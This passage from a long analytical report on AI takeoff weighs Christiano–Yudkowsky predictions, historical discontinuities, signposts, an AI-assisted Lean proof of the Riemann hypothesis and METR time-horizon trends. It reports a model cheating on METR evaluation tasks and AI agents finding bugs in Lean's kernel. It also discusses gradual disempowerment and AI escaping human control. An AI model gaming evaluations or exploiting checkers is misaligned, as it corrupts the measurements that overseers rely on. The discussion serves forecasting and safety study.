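
### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to the dispute, starting from Christiano's essay. Christiano argues that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. He adds that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that would merely transform it.

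Yudkowsky grants that there will be a slightly worse AI first but denies that it must have a large effect. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but less than 10% of their impact on the environment. He adds that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano had already addressed the chimpanzee example in his essay. He argues that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make AI as useful as possible, so they will add generality as early as they can. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still proves that a small change in design can bring a huge range of new abilities.

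Companies have sold a great deal of AI that is far less general than human intelligence, as one would expect if Christiano is right. The chimpanzee argument would be stronger if AI below human level had been commercially useless, but a later jump of the kind Yudkowsky describes is still possible.

Yudkowsky's other main example is the nuclear reactor. In a chain reaction, the multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A tiny change in the reactor can move this factor from 0.999, where the reaction dies out, to 1.001, where it grows. After 10,000 rounds, the first reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its starting level and the second has grown about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky argues that AI could similarly go from mediocre to great at improving itself in only a month.

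The arithmetic is correct, but how sudden the change feels depends on how long each round takes. At a factor of 1.001, doubling takes about 700 rounds. A round takes a fraction of a second in a reactor, while a new generation of AI models still takes months. Crossing the threshold would therefore look undramatic at first, unless the factor were far above 1 or the rounds became much shorter.

The two men made different predictions about the years before superintelligence, some of which we can now compare with events:

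| | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | Poor at first, then steadily better, and a big help to programmers well before the end | Various jumps in ability over the years | Many successive improvements; Anthropic's engineers put their gain in productivity at fourfold |
| Money | Trillions of dollars in research spending, and probably trillions in revenue | Close to impossible | Very heavy investment, but revenues far below trillions |
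| World output | A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Stays on trend until the world ends abruptly | Still on trend |

Coding assistants have followed Christiano's description quite closely. Investment has also grown in line with his view. He guessed in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, and in January 2026 xAI alone closed a $20 billion funding round. World output has so far matched Yudkowsky's expectations, but that is weak evidence for his view because Christiano did not expect output to accelerate sharply by now either.

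Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what the existing evidence showed. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a sudden break in the progress of Go programs. Christiano guessed that progress would look normal if playing strength were plotted against research spending, because DeepMind had put a large team on a problem that individual programmers had previously worked on. When OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes computer code, Yudkowsky thought it had appeared out of nowhere at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was a good demonstration of a product that was not yet useful. More data would not resolve these disagreements, because they are about what to measure.

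In a later conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky named one observation that counted slightly in Christiano's favour. He also said that EfficientZero, a system reported to have learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, would falsify Christiano's view of present-day AI if the report was true.

Christiano repeatedly asked for bets about the coming years, and Yudkowsky answered that his confident claims were about a later stage. That makes his view hard to test, because it allows almost anything to happen before then, including smooth progress. But Christiano's view requires smooth progress, so each year of it is still some evidence for his side. That evidence is weak for anyone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that the decisive change will come from a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

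### How often past technologies jumped

Christiano and Yudkowsky both appealed to the history of technology, mostly through single examples. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. For each trend, it extrapolated past progress and calculated how many years early a new record had arrived. For example, if a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year, an invention that takes it to 800 five years later brings 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

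They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a larger one large. They also judged whether it was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one moderate or large jump. Ten events in all of history caused jumps that were both large and robust, among them:

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
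| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

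Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technology that arrived suddenly. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. They used a newly discovered source of energy, needed a critical mass to work, and came out of a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Yet AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper, so the jump might not appear on a graph of explosive power per dollar.

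Other jumps came when steady progress reached the point where a technology became useful for a new task. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they first did so in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone who had tracked their range and speed separately could have predicted this jump. AI might jump in the same way in jobs where it is of little use until it can finish the whole job without help.

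Several famous inventions caused no jump that the researchers could confirm. Penicillin caused no confirmed jump in the decline of American syphilis deaths, which were already falling fast. The printing press mainly sped up the growth of book production, which doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace concludes that a jump may be a sign of more fast progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

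Between 1984 and 2018, the best chess programs never made ten years' worth of progress in a single jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of its trend. Grace warns that two AI trends are a small sample. Smooth progress can also feel abrupt, as it did in chess, where the world champion was better than every computer until one beat him in a match in 1997.

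The study is a poor guide to how often jumps happen, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. *Discover* reported that AI Impacts offered the public between $50 and $500 for suggestions. The researchers therefore describe their figures as a loose upper bound. About a third of the trends had a large robust jump, and the average rate was one per thousand years per trend. The measured size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extended. They put the *Great Eastern*, a large steamship of the 1850s, about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

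The Royal Navy's largest ships grew at an accelerating rate, along a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s. This was a singularity in the mathematical sense, but nothing much happened when the date arrived. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and by many measures no one built a larger ship for about forty years.

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress is also a problem for AI because its earlier progress was so fast. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, as the world's stock of AI computing power has lately done, ten years of progress is a factor of about 145,000. A hundredfold leap overnight would equal less than four years of progress, too little to count even as a moderate discontinuity. AI could therefore change the world abruptly without a single jump by the study's definition. The study is still a good reason to ask anyone who predicts a jump for specific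 evidence, since most of the trends had no large, robust jump even though the sample was chosen to find them.

### Slow adoption and fast research

The arrival could be gradual even if progress in the laboratory is uneven. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that even inventions made quickly take decades to change an economy. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products from it, and the slow process of people and organisations learning to use those products. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories until owners rebuilt the factories around them, which took about forty years.

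"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to cover even technologies as important as electricity and the internet. It predicts that AI will spread as fast as people, organisations and laws can change, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. It also warns against confusing how many people have tried AI with how much they use it. In one American survey from 2024, about 40% of adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, so the figures are dated, but the distinction still matters.

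Yudkowsky agrees with much of this. He told Christiano that if AI designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients would not get it much sooner, because most of the delay is bureaucratic. Slow adoption was also one of his reasons for expecting world output to stay on trend until the end. Flat growth figures that might reassure the two Princeton researchers would therefore not reassure him. A comment on *Heretical thoughts on AI* similarly argues that evidence for AI having little economic effect counts against a gradual takeoff that shows up in the economy, but doesn't show how fast AI itself is improving.

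The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI research needs very little adoption by outsiders. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is trained, without waiting for hospitals or regulators. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* therefore predicts that AI will automate AI research before it automates the wider economy. It estimates about a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to readily do 20% of the world's intellectual tasks to being able to do all of them in less than three years. The chance of an equally fast rise from 20% to 100% of AI research is about 30%, because AI reaches the 20% mark earlier there.

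The reply rebuts the claim that slow adoption must slow AI research. It does not show that research will keep speeding itself up, which depends on the returns to research and the supply of chips for experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI often has to learn from use in the real world, as self-driving cars did over many years on the road, so slow adoption also slows invention. This is convincing for driving and medicine, but much less so for programming, where a computer can check most results.

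In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds itself up within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a system came much closer to full human ability, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They therefore disagree mainly about how soon it could arrive and how quickly anyone could put it to use.

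A slow arrival would give people more time to respond, but it would not necessarily be safe. Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without any sudden takeover. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over those roles, governments and firms will have less reason to care what people want, and voters and employees will have less power over them. For instance, a state funded by taxes on AI companies can ignore its citizens more easily than one funded by taxes on their wages. Each replacement could look sensible to whoever makes it, because the AI does the job better or more cheaply.

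This argument depends on AI replacing people very widely, so the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would delay that replacement. People might use the time to pass laws that protect their influence, and even voters who no longer work keep formal power over governments. But a loss of control that took thirty years would count as a slow takeoff by Bostrom's definition and quite possibly by Christiano's, and there might never be a particular day when anyone had reason to sound the alarm.

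## Signposts named in advance and how they have fared

AI could slip out of human control without any single event that alarms everyone, so it helps to decide beforehand which events would count as warnings. People have proposed such signposts for the Singularity since at least 1993, and several of their deadlines have passed or are close.

A signpost is informative if someone named it in advance, if it is clear enough for opponents to agree on whether it happened, and if it is much more likely when the Singularity is near than when it is not. If a signpost has a 90% chance of appearing when the Singularity is near and a 60% chance when it is not, then by Bayes's rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, seeing it multiplies the odds of a near Singularity by 1.5. That raises a 20% probability to 27%. If the chances are 90% and 10%, seeing it multiplies the odds by nine and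 raises the 20% to 69%.

A sign's absence can be strong evidence even if its appearance would be weak evidence. If a sign has a 90% chance of appearing when the Singularity is near and a 60% chance when it is not, it would be missing 10% of the time if the Singularity is near and 40% of the time if it is not. Its absence would cut the 20% probability that the Singularity is near to about 6%.

Naming the sign in advance matters because many impressive things could happen in any given year. If twenty feats each have an independent 10% chance of happening in a year, whether or not a Singularity is near, the chance that at least one happens is 88%. Someone who waits for one and then declares it a sign will think they have seen a 10% event, when they had an 88% chance of finding something to point to.

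Signs with a common cause are also easy to count twice. Five independent signs that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would raise a probability of 20% to about 65%. If all five appear because AI has become good at mathematics, they are closer to one sign, and the probability should be closer to 27%.

### Vinge's symptoms and his deadline

In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed symptoms he expected as the Singularity approached. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs, truly productive work would belong to an ever smaller elite, and technological unemployment would finally arrive. Ideas would spread faster, and even the most radical would soon be commonplace. Other creative people would come to share science fiction writers' trouble imagining the future. Vinge had already heard comic-book writers worry about how to draw anything spectacular once ordinary technology could produce every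 visible effect.

The prediction about jobs is half right. Machines now do much work that once took years of training, including programming, but mass unemployment has not followed. Vinge also expected the elite to be the last people doing productive work, but AI could do some research mathematics before it could drive a car everywhere in all conditions.

The faster spread of ideas is a poor signpost, since the telegraph, radio and the internet each sped it up without a Singularity. Altman's remark that wonders become routine describes much the same symptom, but people get used to every new technology. It is nearly impossible to judge whether fiction has lost its plausible futures. Novelists still write about the far future, although Vinge himself had to invent a region of the galaxy where superhuman minds cannot function for *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992).

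Vinge's dates are a better test because they can be proved wrong. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It didn't arrive before 2005, though few people had expected it to, and 2030 is still about four years away. In *Signs of the Singularity*, a 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, he stood by 2030, barring nuclear war or a similar catastrophe.

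Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong, which few later forecasters have done. In 1993 he thought that, in that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would fail to automate the design work that further improvement required. Processor clock speeds did level off in about 2005. Taken alone, this would count as evidence against the Singularity, but engineers put more processors on each chip and computing kept getting cheaper.

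Vinge went further in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* He described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which human engineers would still write the software and large projects would fail more and more spectacularly. Chip makers would stop improving their products because nobody could use the extra power. This has plainly not happened, since AI writes software and its builders cannot get enough chips. That counts in Vinge's favour, but it rules out only one way he could be wrong. A world where AI is very useful and levels off in the 2030s would look the same so far.

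### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has published more dated predictions than anyone else in this debate. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains well over a hundred for 2009 and a similar number for 2019. Kurzweil graded the 2009 predictions himself in 2010. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade both sets.

| Who graded | Year predicted | Right | Wrong |
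|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil (2010) | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers (2013) | 2009 | 42% | 43% |
| Armstrong's volunteers (2020) | 2019 | About 24% | About two-thirds |

The remaining predictions in each row were either partly right or ones the graders could not decide. Kurzweil counted 147 predictions and called 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, a label he gave to predictions he expected to come true a year or two late. Armstrong split the same pages into 172 predictions, and his "right" and "wrong" figures include "weakly true" and "weakly false" answers.

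The volunteers had no reputation at stake, so their figures deserve more trust. Even so, 42% is respectable for specific claims made ten years in advance, many of which must have looked unlikely in 1999. The result for 2019 is much worse, and Kurzweil mostly went wrong by expecting things too soon.

That record alone would be a reason to add years to Kurzweil's dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. But 2029 seemed far too early to most researchers when he chose it, and it now falls within Hassabis's range for AGI. The record is weaker evidence about 2045, because no prediction in either batch tested whether machines would redesign themselves faster than people could follow.

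Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell the machine from a person. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, found that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time in five-minute conversations. That result would settle a loosely worded prediction, but it does not settle Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, because its rules require interviews lasting hours.

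### The pace of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, makes month-by-month predictions that readers can check against events. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, then takes over AI research, and reaches superintelligence by about the end of that year.

AI 2027 made predictions for 2025 that its authors later graded. They judged that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised that figure to closer to 75%. For example, the scenario predicted that the best AI agents would solve 85% of a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, but they solved about 75%.

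Progress at 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace would delay its superhuman programmer by only about 8 to 12 months. The scenario puts that milestone 23 months after its publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. At 75%, it would take about 31 months and arrive in November 2027.

This calculation assumes that actual progress will keep falling behind the scenario by the same proportion, which nobody has tested. The months graded so far cover the part of the scenario in which people still did nearly all the research. Someone who expected steady progress and no intelligence explosion could have made much the same predictions for 2025. A good score for that year is therefore evidence that the authors know the field well, but hardly any evidence that the explosion will follow. They also graded their own work, as Kurzweil did, although they reported that their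 predictions had been too fast.

### Newman's indicators and the Marcus–Brundage tasks

In January 2025 Steve Newman, an engineer who co-founded the company behind Google Docs, described the slowest and the fastest path to AGI that he could seriously defend. By AGI he meant AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. He looked for indicators that would differ between the two paths. On the fast path he expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Even on that path, he had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028.

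Some of Newman's indicators have clearly appeared. Reasoning models keep improving, spending on data centres keeps growing, and agents can pursue a goal for a long time, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The evidence on others is mixed. He looked for ordinary organisations to adopt AI as easily as they take on a new employee, but some firms that announced replacements have been rehiring. He also looked for at least one breakthrough a year as large as the first reasoning models, and thought the fast path would probably need one that lets AI learn continually from experience. Bostrom still found that ability missing in July 2026. Nearly everything on Newman's list should have arrived this year, but as the year ends, one of the most important items is still absent, at least from published systems.

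Newman thought the most important sign was how much AI speeds up AI research, but he doubted that outsiders would be able to see it.

Gary Marcus bet on a similar disagreement with Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel.

| Tasks | Where they stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film; follow a new novel (two tasks) | Partly done at least; the wording leaves much to the judges |
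| Write biographies, and legal briefs, without inventing anything (two tasks) | Fluent, but courts have repeatedly caught invented cases in AI-written briefs |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Open; "almost any" is a high bar |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Open; AI writes far longer programs, but few come with a proof that they are free of bugs |
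| Write a Pulitzer-quality book; an Oscar-quality screenplay (two tasks) | No accepted example |
| Make a Nobel-quality discovery with little or no human help | Open; people steered the leading candidates |
| Turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check | Close, and possibly done |

In July, Marcus counted at most two tasks. The last task has since seen the most progress. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use proof-checking software, reports that Anthropic produced a checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines. The company Axiom did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is one of the longest in mathematics. Nobody had claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions in Axiom's version.

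The list's signposts were clearly named in advance, which is good, but they are only moderately precise, since "Pulitzer-quality" depends on who judges. The list's main strength is its breadth. If AGI were not near, AI that could do eight of the ten tasks would be much more surprising than AI that was brilliant at one.

### What Alpöge released

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 is the most impressive event yet offered as a sign. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for numbers s above 1. Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even integers, the function is zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. These zeros determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their average density. If the hypothesis is true, a standard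 formula predicts the number of primes below a trillion, which is about 37.6 billion, to within about 1.1 million.

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. He and an internal version of Claude had worked on it for roughly six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, by his account, he steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

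He also wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he said this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Some later articles still give the larger number. The length of the prose version doesn't affect whether the proof is right, because the checkers read the code.

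### What the Lean checks established

A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from the axioms. Xena warns that "checked in Lean" can still mislead, especially when AI wrote the code. The kernel checks the proof of the statement in the code, which may not be the statement in the headline. The post gives the example of two lines that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but are false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

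In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Three papers without Lean code contained a sign error and have been retracted.

The Riemann proof was much easier to define precisely because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a short, expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. By contrast, one proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions that somebody has to read.

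Early reports disagree about how far the proof had been checked. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, written on the day of the announcement, called the result unverified. That was correct until that evening, when Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel had accepted every module, and two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof, the faster one in just over three minutes.

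The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that it passes all four of Xena's tests: the statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Dozens of people had compiled it. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, noted that on 22 November Sutherland's log still listed some additional checks as unfinished, including the official kernel's recheck of the entire proof in a single file and an end-to-end check. The same kernel had already passed every module separately, so the unfinished checks left the record incomplete but gave little reason to doubt the proof.

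The kernel itself may still have bugs, as it has in the past. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents had become very good at finding them, which led to two public post-mortems in August. His team responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it is reliable. Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision, so one of the programs that accepted Claude's proof was also Claude's work. But the official kernel and nanoda, a checker written in a different programming language, also accepted the proof, and all three are unlikely to share the same mistake. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless somebody had asked it to.

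On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, again with Claude's help. One, meant to be readable, has about 300,000 lines, and the other has 76,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the 76,000-line version a day later and found no errors. As of early December, the chance that the theorem is false, or that the code proves something else, seems very small.

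### What human review still has to do

The remaining work is mostly to understand the proof. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, pointed out that no human yet fully understands it. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report from the start of December, lists the attempts to explain it. Rubinstein has set out the central argument in 15 steps, and two other projects have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the writing, and no one had completed a full independent review at the time of the report.

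Rubinstein's own account was incomplete at 265 pages because several intermediate results still lacked a proof that people could readily follow. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, offers a short derivation but says that it leaves one necessary arithmetic bound unproved. The Lean proof has no such gaps, but a mathematician who wants to use its ideas elsewhere needs these explanations.

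The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the hypothesis the most classical and compelling of the institute's seven million-dollar prize problems. The prize rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules date from before AI and that the institute had not decided what to do. The delay should not count as doubt about the theorem, because it concerns credit and procedure.

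### The other results of November

The month's other results vary widely in how well they have been checked. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released Lean proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. The conjecture is related to the question of whether P equals NP. According to Anthropic's paper, only AI readers had judged whether the Lean statements matched the mathematical claims, and Xena warns about mismatches between the two.

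The physics results are less certain. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page paper, written with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. VentureBeat described it as unverified and contested. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, worked with the same model on defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points. He called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

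OpenAI also claimed progress on the equations behind the strong nuclear force and on a completion of the Standard Model. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, skimmed the 1,147 pages of supporting material and called the claims a publicity stunt. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he objects that the supposed completion of the Standard Model lacks a Higgs field, the part of the theory that gives particles their mass. Lean can confirm that a construction has the properties in its formal statement, but not that it describes the physical world.

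### How much the Riemann proof should change anyone's mind

None of the lists above included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The closest item is the discovery task in the Marcus–Brundage bet, which the proof probably fails because Alpöge chose the problem and set the direction. Altman had proposed a comparable test for physics. In September 2025 he asked David Deutsch, a physicist who doubts that chatbots are on the way to general intelligence, whether a model that worked out quantum gravity and could explain how it did so would change his mind. Deutsch agreed that it would. Chandrasekaran's contested paper is still some way from meeting that test.

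The proof is a weak example of a signpost named in advance, but it is hard to call it cherry-picked, because mathematicians have treated this problem as the most important to solve for over a century. It is nearly perfect on clarity. The remaining question is how likely the proof would have been if no Singularity were near.

Newman's two paths are useful here because he described them in advance. On his fast path, AI becomes far better than people at self-contained mathematics and programming while still struggling with messier work. On his slow path, AI also produces increasingly impressive results on problems with clear right and wrong answers, but it affects the world less than people expected. A spectacular proof is therefore consistent with both paths. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a program such as Lean can check whether an attempt has worked, at any time and without risk.

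On the same day as Alpöge, another mathematician released a rival, human-written proof of under 1,000 pages. The mathematician had worked on it for more than a decade and released it earlier than planned because of Anthropic's news. If the proof is correct, people were about to solve the problem without Claude, which weakens the case for a superhuman achievement.

On the other side, many experts had spent little time on the Riemann hypothesis because they saw no way to approach it, and hardly anyone in 2024 would have expected an AI system to do most of the work of proving it within two years. The proof should substantially change the mind of anyone who thought AI had reached a plateau. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reprints a comment by Eugenia Cheng comparing the proof to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, which is a feat of engineering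 but not of mountaineering. That may be fair to mathematics as a human pursuit, but the feat of engineering is what matters for judging how capable the machines are.

Someone who starts at 20% and thinks the proof is twice as likely if a Singularity is near as if it isn't should move to 33%. Moving to 69% would require thinking it nine times as likely, which is hard to defend because both of Newman's paths lead to something like the proof. The figure also depends on what "Singularity" means. The proof is decent evidence that minds better than ours at some of the hardest intellectual work are close, which was Vinge's concern. It is weaker evidence for Good's runaway, because proving theorems about prime numbers does not build a better AI model. It also falls far short of the general superintelligence that Musk greeted in his reply.

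A comparable discovery in a field such as medicine or materials science would be more informative. These fields have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so answers have to come from slow experiments. If AI is strong only at work a computer can check, such discoveries should be rare.

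## Whether measured AI progress is speeding up

Measuring the rate of AI progress requires repeating the same measurement for years, because a single event, such as a proof or a discovery, doesn't show a rate. METR and Epoch AI both publish such series, and both show fast growth. But a Singularity in the mathematical sense requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, whereas in exponential growth, however fast, it stays constant.

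### Telling a hyperbola from an exponential

Anil Seth's warning was that every point on an exponential curve looks like the turning point. The algebra bears him out. If y grows exponentially at the rate k, then its growth over the next s years is

$$\frac{y(t+s)}{y(t)} = e^{ks}$$

The date t has dropped out, so the climb ahead is equally steep from every point.

Seth's remark fails for a hyperbola. If y = C/(T − t), with T the date on which y becomes infinite, then

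$$\frac{y(t+s)}{y(t)} = \frac{T-t}{T-t-s}$$

Here the growth rate depends on the date. With ten years left, y grows by 11% in the next year, and with two years left it doubles. An observer could work out the final date, because the time left always equals the length of the last doubling. Von Foerster's population curve had almost exactly this form. The practical difficulty is getting measurements good enough to show the doublings getting shorter.

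### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known series. METR timed human experts on software and reasoning tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. The time people needed turned out to predict well whether a model would succeed. METR therefore fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}}$$

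where t is the time a task takes people and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The hours are human hours, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as older models.

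*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a horizon of about a work week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The last column is calculated from these figures and the release dates, taking a work week as 40 hours.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
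|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours | 4.0 months |

The doubling time fell by almost half around the end of 2024 and has not clearly fallen since. If the horizon had followed a simple hyperbola, and a three-month doubling had ended in February 2026, it would have reached infinity three months later, in May. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Faisal, citing The Information, puts the doubling time in that update at 3.6 months.

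The later rows are much less certain than they look. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-5 is about eight months at the lower figure, which would be a slowdown, and about six weeks at the upper. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. The interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few failures to show where its ability ends. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

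Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In June 2026 METR had three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but regarded none as robust, because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports the estimates as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR drops those runs, and over 270 if cheating counts as success. The lowest and highest differ by more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

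The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, from 165 days to 131, because the new set changed the scores of models already on the chart. The scores of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's score rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%.

November's update added much longer tasks, which should help measure models like Astra. But timing people on such tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones. Where these lengths are estimated rather than timed, errors in them would distort the part of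 the curve where a speed-up would show.

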